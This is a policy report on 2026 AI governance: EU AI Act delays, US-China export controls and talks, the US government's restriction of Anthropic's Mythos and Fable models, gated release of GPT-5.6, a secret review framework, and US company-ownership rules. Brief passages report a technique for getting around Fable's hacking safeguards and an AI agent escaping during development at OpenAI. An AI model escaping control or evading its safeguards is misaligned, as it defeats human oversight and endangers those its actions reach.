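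Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, extended the idea to the EU in 2012 as the "Brussels effect". She argued that a strict rule spreads when the market behind it is large, the regulator can enforce it, customers cannot easily move away, and firms find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than a separate version for Europe. For example, the EU required a common charging port in 2022, and Apple put it on new iPhones everywhere in 2023. Most of the evidence is cases like this one, so it is hard to say how often a European rule fails to spread.

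AI only partly meets Bradford's last condition. Companies can easily withhold software from one region. In 2024 Apple held back its new AI features from the EU, and Meta refused to release some of its models there. Training is harder to divide by region. A developer who must document or test a model before selling it in Europe has already done most of the work needed to offer the same assurance elsewhere.

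Legislatures may also copy European rules. Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. Clifford Chance's *Tech Policy Unit Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes it as sorting systems into three levels of risk and requiring human oversight of the highest. The EU's AI Act uses a similar scheme, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that Vietnam borrowed from it.

### The delay to the EU's AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024, and its main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. On 7 May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027. High-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety laws would have until August 2028, a year later than planned. Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) attributes the change to unfinished technical standards and guidance,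 without which companies could not be sure how to comply.

Competition probably contributed. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had told the EU in 2024 that its technology rules were holding back its firms, and the American government had been complaining about them too. But a government trying mainly to keep up with rivals would probably have cut the duties themselves, and the negotiators kept most of them. They also added a ban, starting in December 2026, on "nudifier" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. The duty to label certain AI-generated content still began on 2 August 2026, though the deal gave older systems four extra months to mark their output.

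So far, the delay seems to reflect a shortage of state capacity more than competitive pressure. Either way, the companies do not have to meet the duties until the new dates arrive. If the standards are ready by late 2027 and legislators postpone the duties again, unfinished standards will no longer be a good explanation.

### Controls that face outward

Rivalry can also lead governments to tighten controls. A government that wants to win a race has a motive to limit exports, because the limit is meant to harm its rival more than the lost sales harm its own country. It also has a motive not to require model testing, which slows its own developers. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States tightened its limits on advanced AI chips just before Trump met Xi Jinping in November.

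Controls aimed at other countries can prompt those countries to impose similar ones. In August 2020 China added AI technologies, including systems that recommend content to individual users, to its list of restricted exports. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* notes that China did this three weeks after an executive order by Trump. Such controls can also backfire. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expect further American limits to push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

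China's latest proposal is broader. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the export control list. According to the state newspaper Global Times, in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. It would restrict, but not ban, exports of other items, such as designs for advanced AI chips. In *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), DIGITIMES expects clearer limits for Chinese AI companies expanding overseas.

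The draft does little to stop Chinese companies from earning money abroad. AsiaOne reported that foreign customers could still use the models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and that technology already public would be exempt. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, and mentioned AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself. That aim is plausible, since a provider can cut off a customer who connects to its servers but not one who has a copy of the model. But the design also suits a government that wants to sell AI services while keeping the technology behind them.

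A ministry spokesperson denied that China's draft export controls on AI technology targeted any country, but Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), warned that the United States might soon retaliate. In July the Trivium China Podcast had already reported that China was considering limits on the spread of its open models abroad while the United States moved to limit their entry. A simple race to the bottom would predict looser controls, whereas the two rivals are tightening controls against each other, though neither step makes AI safer at home.

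### China's controls at home

A better test is whether China restricts AI at home while it is trying to catch up. On 8 May 2026 three Chinese agencies issued a policy on AI agents. It distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make autonomously. Users must be able to know about the autonomous decisions and overrule them. High-risk sectors would face strong regulation, while industry would largely regulate itself elsewhere.

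However, Hogan Lovells points out that the policy does not have the force of law. It is also meant to increase the use of agents. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official gave privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as reasons for the policy, and in the same answer cited a national target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and similar applications by 2027. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls this combination of faster development and stronger security a "familiar dual-track playbook". We can infer little from a non-binding text of this kind about how much growth China would give up for safety.

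Chinese officials softened the parts of their binding chatbot rules that would have held back the industry but kept the parts that protect the Communist Party. A draft of April 2023 would have required providers to ensure that their training data and output were true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. The final version, in force since August 2023, requires only effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempts research and services not offered to the Chinese public. Output must still uphold "core socialist values", and any service capable of influencing public opinion must still pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

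In the game's terms, the party expects uncontrolled political speech to cause harm well above 1, so it tightens controls regardless of what the United States does. Rivalry does not seem to weaken controls on political speech, but it may weaken those that address other harms. However, the drafters in 2023 may have cared more about domestic growth than about American competitors.

Chinese developers bear a regulatory burden that their American rivals escape, so it is wrong to say that China leaves its firms alone. The burden seems manageable, since regulators had registered about 300 services by the end of 2024. But a censorship check does not show that a model is safe to release, so Americans who worry about dangerous capabilities cannot assume that China's heavy regulation includes testing for them.

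### The talks between the United States and China

If rivalry does keep each country from tightening controls alone, the two could try to tighten them together. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When they met in Washington in September, Trump was still arguing for unrestricted development to protect the American lead. He had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said it must remain "always under human control", The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported.

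The summit set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthroughs.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that both wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Faisal (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*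 that Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition.

That may be why the agreement was possible. Neither leader wants a machine to start a war on his behalf, so each has reason to keep humans in charge even if the other does not. An agreement to do what both would do anyway is useful as reassurance, but it does not show that they can escape the prisoner's dilemma. Neither summit produced a harder kind of agreement, a limit on commercial developers that each government would drop if it acted alone.

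The incident channel could still help, because neither side can hold the other to a bargain without knowing what the other is doing. How much it helps depends partly on what the two governments want from it. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated earlier AI talks as one way to steady the whole relationship, while American national security officials concentrated on technical risks. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese university institute, complained that Beijing had not published a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue, which left the Americans to shape it.

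Weak technical capacity can limit cooperation even when trust is not the problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders can want cooperation and still get "a channel rather than a process" if their agencies cannot evaluate models or agree on thresholds. A hotline would let Washington tell Beijing that an American AI agent had escaped, but to agree on which models are too dangerous to release, both governments would need officials who can test them.

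## Licensing of the most capable AI models

No American law requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. But in June 2026 the US government kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for eighteen days and then had a say in who could use a new model from OpenAI. Critics on the left and the right call this licensing, while the White House calls its system voluntary, and they disagree partly about what a licence is.

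### What makes a control a licence

A licence differs from weaker controls because an official may refuse to grant it. The Sanders and Casar bill on superintelligence would create a licensing system in this sense.

Registration demands less than licensing. A developer would have to tell an authority who it is and what it is releasing, but the authority could not reject a complete and truthful form. Companies House works roughly like this, since it checks who the directors are but not whether the company is a good idea.

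Under a disclosure duty, a developer must publish or report certain facts, such as the results of its safety tests, but can release the model even if the results are alarming. Most of the FRONTIER Act consists of disclosure duties, although it adds audits. In a voluntary review, officials test a model before release, but the developer may decline to take part or ignore what they find.

The wording of a rule does not always show which of these it is. A registry that rejects forms over trivial errors is in effect granting licences, and a voluntary review comes close to licensing if developers believe officials will punish them for not taking part. It therefore matters what happens to a firm that goes ahead without consent.

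People who favour licensing often compare it to the approval of new medicines. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, calls the comparison imperfect. A drug is a compound with a known formula, but a model's behaviour changes with fine-tuning (further training on new data), with what users type, and with the other systems it connects to. Researchers also dispute many of the tests for harm. A model could pass an examination and later become dangerous when connected to a new tool. Officials therefore have reason to keep checking models after release and to put limited trust in any single examination.

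### From Mythos to the June order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems without human help, so Anthropic did not release it to the public and instead gave about 50 organisations access to find and repair flaws in their software. When the company planned to give another 70 access, the White House objected. It cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the model's existing users and the government.

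The administration had until then mostly left AI developers alone. On 5 May Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had signed agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar agreements. The department later removed an announcement about the testing from its website, according to the news agency ANI (2026).

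On 21 May, Trump withdrew a draft executive order that would have set up a voluntary review lasting up to 90 days. Tech Jack Solutions' *No Gate, Just Sharing* then advised companies to expect no mandatory federal check before release, "not now, and not in the near term". That was a fair reading of the policy at the time, but it held true for about three weeks.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, differed from the draft mainly by cutting the review to 30 days and adding a clause disclaiming any licensing requirement. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gives the full text, with the review in section 3.

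Officials first had to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, would use it to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Because the threshold is secret, a developer has to ask whether its model is covered. Under the order's wording, only hacking ability counts, so a model that was good at designing pathogens but could not hack would not be covered.

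A developer with a covered model could then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with *trusted partners*, the organisations allowed to use a restricted model early. The government would help choose these partners. The law firm Fenwick pointed out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the public usually gets a model only after the partners do, so the total delay could exceed 30 days.

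The disclaimer, clause 3(c), begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a licensing requirement, which means only that agencies cannot use section 3 as their legal authority for one. Fenwick read it more broadly, as barring the government from making the review mandatory, but agencies keep whatever powers they have under other laws, as section 5 of the order confirms. Section 5 adds that the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue to make officials follow clause 3(c).

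### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June, ten days after the order, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used them fairly regularly to stop chips and chip-making equipment from reaching specific Chinese buyers.

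Lutnick's far broader letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Fable 5 was the version ordinary customers used, with extra safeguards against hacking.

The immediate cause seems to have been a tip from an American company, which had reportedly told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputed the danger and complained that it had received only verbal evidence of the technique. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and had exposed a few minor weaknesses that were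 already known and that other models could also find.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government has not published its evidence. Lawyers at Mayer Brown were sceptical of the letter's legal basis but thought the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual reason to worry about foreign military intelligence.

#### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation under that act lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

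The regulation was a poor fit for a worldwide ban because it concerns spies from a short list of countries, but the letter applied equally to ordinary civilians in other countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick did not identify the military intelligence uses he had in mind.

#### Whether using a model is an export

A more fundamental problem was that both provisions concern exports, and it is not obvious that Anthropic was exporting anything. Someone who uses Fable types a question and receives an answer, but the model's parameters never leave Anthropic's servers.

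For years the Commerce Department had held that such use is not an export. It wrote in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a customer can use software remotely without an export taking place, so long as no technology or source code changes hands. Cloud companies built their businesses on that advice. Mayer Brown also points to a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it does not already have that power.

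The letter was also difficult to apply to foreigners inside the United States. Export law treats some disclosures to them as exports, known as "deemed exports". For example, an engineer who shows controlled source code to a Chinese colleague in Texas has legally exported it to China. A deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, and the department explained in 2016 that the mere ability to access technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed.

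The government's best argument is probably distillation. A rival can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, so access may gradually give away what export law is meant to protect. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The Harvard essay gives a reason to doubt that this is enough, by analogy with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule exempts a finished program even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

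Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another approach, which is to treat individual answers as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. This avoids the question of whether anything has been released, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted two models by name and did not mention answers or any controlled items they could help someone make.

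The government would have had a stronger legal basis if it had kept a Biden administration rule that put the parameters of advanced models on the export control list. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it believed would have stifled innovation. But even that rule covered only the models' parameters, not their use over the internet. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but Congress has exempted "informational materials" from the main sanctions statute, and Fable's answers may qualify.

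#### Why the models went dark for everyone

Anthropic cut off Americans, which Lutnick had not ordered, because it could not tell them apart from other users. Export law defines a foreign person by citizenship and permanent residence, so blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed a French student in Boston and wrongly cut off an American on holiday in Paris.

To comply by evening, Anthropic would have needed a reliable record of each user's legal status, which few online services keep. In 2024 the Commerce Department had itself proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers, but mainly to identify who was renting computers.

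On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting a group of trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, so Fable's customers still had no access.

The Commerce Department ended the restrictions on both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Anthropic had by then strengthened its security with the government's help. No outsider has been able to compare the fix with the original flaw, so it is unclear whether the eighteen days of restrictions improved safety much.

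### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline. OpenAI and the administration both considered it about as capable as Mythos, according to CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). The White House asked OpenAI to release it first to a small number of approved partners, and the company agreed.

In a memo to staff on 25 June, Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer" and that OpenAI had told officials this was not how it wanted to release models in the long term. Partners got the limited version the next day. On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, thirteen days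 after the limited release.

The restriction on OpenAI was harder to contest than the one on Anthropic because officials used no formal power. OpenAI had agreed to a request, so there was no order for a judge to set aside. In Anthropic's case, Lutnick's letter made legal claims that a lawyer could attack. CNN found that AI companies were unsure which part of the government was in charge, since the Commerce Department had dealt with Anthropic and the White House with OpenAI.

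Google was next. On 21 July it announced that it had given the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber.

### The unpublished framework

Order 14409 gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary review. A White House official told Axios on 3 August that they had finished on time (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, White House staff went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies. The White House did not plan to publish it and would share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

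The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and who has seen it. There may be a good reason to keep the test itself secret, because a developer could train a model to score just below a known threshold. That reason does not apply to the name of the official who decides or the procedure for challenging a decision. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups from left and right have asked for the framework to be published.

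The public knows about the framework only through people who attended the meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies would share the review, with no single office in charge.

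During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) treats the limit on employee access as significant because many earlier proposals ignored what companies do with models before release. A rule that applied only from launch would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model.

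However, the limit on internal use might not help much, because officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch. An agent could escape months earlier, during development, as OpenAI's did.

#### Open-weight models

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework leaves out open-weight models, citing three people familiar with it. On safety grounds alone, this looks backwards. A check before release matters more for open-weight models because nobody can recall them, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable off in an evening.

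Still, there are reasons for the exemption. Open models have so far been less capable than the best closed ones. The strongest open models are often Chinese, and Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer for an American security review. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that the framework was never suited to those models, and that limits on their use in America were a separate dispute (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

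Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, sees another motive. He thinks the administration fears a few closed American companies dominating AI more than it fears competition from Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, warned that the exemption could help Chinese developers.

The exemption also weakens the case for reviewing closed models if open ones catch up. Delaying an American product by 30 days achieves little once anyone can download a model that is just as good at hacking. For now, the delay may give defenders some time to repair their software, as Anthropic's first partners did with Mythos.

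### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the American system "voluntary" in name only. It argues that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together amount to one. The government now sets the standard that models must meet, has a say in who gets early access, and decides when the public can have them. Companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic.

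Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also describes a "de facto licensing regime", and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology prefers the term "soft compliance". She thinks a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides its model is a national security risk, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 2026).

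Officials have consistently called the framework voluntary, and the text of the order supports this description. Clause 3(c) disclaims any requirement for a licence or for clearance before release. An official told CNN that the administration was collaborating with developers on "shared approaches". If this account is complete, the government offers advice and testing, and the developer decides when to launch. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, also describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing, but it was written in July, before officials had completed the framework.

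The critics' case depends on developers cooperating out of fear, which is hard to establish. Two weeks after Lutnick's letter, OpenAI accepted a limit it disliked, and the timing suggests that fear may have played a part. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep officials happy, since the federal government is a large customer. It may also have agreed that a staggered release was prudent for a model as capable as Mythos.

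Anthropic had not refused a review, and had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Its experience therefore does not show that the government punishes companies for refusing, but it does suggest that cooperation offers little protection. An ordinary licence holder, by contrast, can usually count on keeping the licence unless something changes, and can appeal if an official revokes it.

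A separate dispute provides better evidence of retaliation. In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The government was expected to fight the ruling, which did not concern the export letter. Still, a developer who had read the ruling could reasonably worry about refusing a government request.

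Lutnick's letter was plainly a licensing requirement, although it applied to only two products. The release of GPT-5.6 worked like licensing, because officials approved the early users and OpenAI waited for clearance before a general launch. The August framework may or may not amount to licensing. Publishing it would help settle the question, but the clearest test would be a developer declining the review and launching a covered model anyway.

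Many of the critics would accept some form of licensing if Congress wrote the rules. In June, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and review by judges. Representative Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge instead of the national security agencies. Thierer's objection goes further because he worries about the burden itself.

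### The lawsuit over Fable

A lawsuit might have settled whether the Commerce Department had the power it claimed. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American start-up whose litigation software relied on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington. Legion had employees in Canada, so even a ban that exempted Americans would have affected it. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

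Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded the export control act, and that Fable and its answers were informational materials outside the government's authority. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The judge never decided whether using a model remotely is an export.

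That leaves the department free to try again. Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could extend to any company selling AI products through the cloud, especially security tools that could be used for attacks. American courts sometimes decide a dispute that has already ended, if it is likely to recur and always ends before a lawsuit can finish. But the plaintiff has to stay in court to ask for that, and a small company that has its product back may not want to keep paying for the lawsuit.

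### What the case reveals about will and capacity

Trump withdrew a voluntary 90-day review in May, and in June his administration took a product away from what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people, a much harsher act than the review would have been. A better explanation than a general preference for light regulation is that officials want to be able to intervene when a particular model alarms them, but are much less keen on a standing procedure that would apply to every developer and limit their own choices.

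If funding is a sign of commitment, as Post and colleagues suggested, the order also shows rather little commitment. The Congressional Research Service found that the order relies on existing budgets, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for a new clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws. It was also unclear what resources agencies would have for building the classified test. Reviewing every leading model takes far more money than sending a letter, because it requires specialists year after year.

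The government has the capacity to stop a closed American model very quickly, because a few companies make the most capable ones and run them on servers they control. A single letter was enough to remove Fable worldwide. Choosing who could keep using a model was harder. Officials managed it only by drawing up a list of trusted partners, which works for dozens of organisations but not for millions of users.

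The government's ability to judge models is harder to assess. The government learned of the weakness in Fable from a private company, although government staff had helped test the safeguards. A regulator may well learn of faults from outsiders, as car safety agencies do from drivers, but it then needs staff who can tell a serious fault from a trivial one. The main federal unit for this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The week Anthropic released a public version of Mythos, Gizmodo reported that the White House had curbed CAISI's role.

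Responsibility for the framework is also divided. Yicai reported in August that Lutnick, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were leading the work together, with no one official in charge. The Congressional Research Service identified further risks that would remain even if the agencies worked well together. Major developers could decline to take part, 30 days could be too short to find a problem, and the sensitive details that agencies collect about each model could attract hackers.

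## Company ownership and bank customer checks

On 11 August 2026, the US Treasury permanently ended the requirement for American companies to report who owns them, while the government was adding controls on AI models. A week earlier, White House staff had taken AI developers through the secret framework for reviewing new models.

An AI-empowered actor usually needs a company and a bank account, because customers want a contract with someone they can sue and staff want to be paid by an employer that legally exists. A registry or a bank may ask who owns or controls the company and the account.

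### How a shell company hides its owner

A shell company has little or no staff or operations of its own. Many have ordinary, lawful uses. A family may use one to hold a building, or a developer may use one to keep each project's debts separate.

Shell companies can hide people because one company can own another. Suppose a man owns company A, in a country that keeps owners secret. A owns B, and B owns C, which opens a bank account in Ohio. Anyone who looks up C can trace its ownership to B and then A, but not to him. He can also pay a nominee to appear as director or shareholder at any point in the chain. The FACT Coalition (2022), which campaigns for financial transparency, asked the US Treasury to make companies report every link between themselves and an indirect owner, arguing that the register would otherwise be incomplete.

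Anyone running a shell company used to have to file returns, answer the bank's letters and maintain a believable website. AI can do most of that, so one person can plausibly run dozens. The main remaining obstacle is a check on the human owner, but most American states register companies without asking for the owners' names.

### The Corporate Transparency Act and its reversal

Congress tried to fill that gap with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on 1 January 2021. It required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's financial crime agency. Companies had to give the name, birth date, address and identity document number of anyone who owned at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it. FinCEN said in *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2021) that the reports would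 help it combat money laundering, terrorist financing and tax fraud. The database was open to the police but not to the public.

The duty to report beneficial owners began on 1 January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Congress exempted firms with more than 20 full-time American employees and over $5 million in sales, because a business of that size is unlikely to be a shell. Small firms therefore had to do nearly all the paperwork.

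Federal judges blocked the Corporate Transparency Act's ownership reporting rule nationwide in late 2024 and early 2025. On 2 March 2025 the Treasury said it would not enforce the act against American citizens or domestic companies, and on 26 March FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting them. About 20,000 foreign companies still had to report, roughly one in 1,600 of the companies originally covered.

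The final rule of August 2026 made the exemption permanent. Under it, FinCEN will also delete the information Americans have already reported, in a single operation that identifies them by documents such as US passports and driver's licences. FinCEN will announce on its website when it has finished but will not confirm individual deletions, according to Goldstein, Santangelo and colleagues in *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements*. Any details about Americans that reach the database after 10 February 2027 will stay in it.

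The exemption depends on where a company was formed, regardless of who owns it. A foreign investor who registers an existing overseas company in Delaware must still report. If the same investor forms a new company there instead, nobody has to report.

### The case for ending the reports and the case for keeping them

The Treasury's main argument for the rule is that it reduces the burden on businesses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the US Treasury announcement that the rule relieved "millions of law-abiding business owners" without compromising national security. Venable's *FinCEN Finalizes a "Permanent" Corporate Transparency Act Rule* quotes FinCEN conceding that its original rule had been "inadequately appreciative of business burden" and "in retrospect, an unnecessarily broad approach".

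The reporting requirement burdened some companies much more than others. In 2022 FinCEN estimated that a company with a simple structure would spend about $85 on its first report, that companies with more complicated ownership would spend far more, and that the first-year total would be $22.7 billion. Owners also had to report changes within 30 days, and wilful failure to report could lead to prison, which frightened people who had never heard of the law. But the first report cost the most, and many companies had already filed it by March 2025, so ending the requirement could not recover that money.

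FinCEN also never checked whether the reports were true, so a launderer could name his cousin as the company's owner. This weakens the case for the register, though a false report would at least have given prosecutors a simple offence to charge.

Supporters of reporting answer that bank records are a poor substitute. A company can own a house or sign a lease without an account at an American bank, and an investigator who wants bank records must first find out which bank holds them. A central register lets the investigator search by a person's name and find the companies that person owns or controls.

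On 27 October, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to restore the reports. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, they argue that FinCEN rewrote the act by exempting nearly every company Congress meant to cover. The act lets the Treasury secretary exempt a class of companies only after finding that their reports would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful to investigators. That will be hard to show for more than 99.9% of the companies Congress meant to cover. The states also say the deletion would break federal rules on keeping records.

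By contrast, twenty-five other states have urged the Supreme Court to hear two cases on whether the act is constitutional. If the act survives, Venable notes, a later administration could require the reports again. It could not recover the deleted data, so millions of companies would have to file again. The deletion is therefore a stronger sign of what the administration wants than the exemption, which a successor could reverse.

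### What American banks still have to ask

With the register gone, the main American check on who owns a company is the one carried out by banks. A 2016 FinCEN rule, in force since May 2018, requires banks, stockbrokers, mutual funds and futures brokers to identify the people who own or control their business customers. Congress had expected the register to replace some of these checks and told FinCEN to revise the rule by 1 January 2025, but FinCEN missed the deadline (DLA Piper, 2026).

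The first change came on 13 February 2026, when FinCEN stopped requiring a check every time an existing customer opened another account. The relief was limited. Davis Polk's *FinCEN streamlines CDD requirements, reducing compliance burden for covered financial institutions* explains that since 2018 banks had been able to reuse old information if the customer confirmed it was still correct.

On 17 November FinCEN proposed to write this relief into the rule and to add new provisions. The table draws on two accounts of the proposal, WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) and Gayed's *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (2026).

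| | Rule of 2016 | Proposal of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as an owner | Anyone with 25% or more, and a person in control | No change |
| When the bank must check | At every new account | At the first account, when facts cast doubt on the old information, or when the bank's own risk procedures call for it |
| Number an American owner gives | Social Security number, with a taxpayer number as a substitute | Social Security number only |
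| Where the details come from | Usually the person opening the account | Other sources too, if that person certifies them |
| Immigration status | No provision | The bank may ask where other signs of risk justify it |

Journalists found the proposal hard to summarise. EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes changes to customer due diligence rules* (2026) emphasised relief, while EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes expanded customer checks for financial firms* (2026), published two days later, described the same proposal as an expansion. Banks would check customers less often but could ask them for more information. The second headline was more misleading, because banks already have to identify companies' owners.

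How much work the change would save is unknown, and FinCEN published no estimate. It did estimate the number of business accounts, at about 5.46 million a year, by multiplying 14,554 institutions by an assumed 1.5 accounts a day and 250 working days. It admitted that it had little basis for the 1.5.

#### Immigration status

The new provisions come from Executive Order 14406, *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 19 May. It required the Treasury to propose stronger customer checks within 90 days, and the Treasury did so about three months late. The order is mainly about immigrants without permission to work. Its stated reasons are that they may lose their wages and default on loans, and that their employers may hide payrolls from the tax authorities.

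Trump did not order banks to verify every customer's citizenship, although his officials had reportedly considered it, according to Cooley's *White House Issues Executive Orders Targeting Financial System Integrity, Fintech Innovation*. FinCEN's proposal also lets banks ask about citizenship without requiring them to. This can still push banks to ask, because a compliance officer may worry that an examiner will object if the bank never does. In June, Volkova (2026) reported in *CFPB, Fincen guidance casts a pall over ITIN lending* that earlier guidance could discourage mortgages for people who use individual taxpayer identification numbers (ITINs), which FinCEN now wants to exclude. Asking also carries a risk, according to WilmerHale, because states or a future administration may examine why a bank asked and whether it passed the answers to immigration officers.

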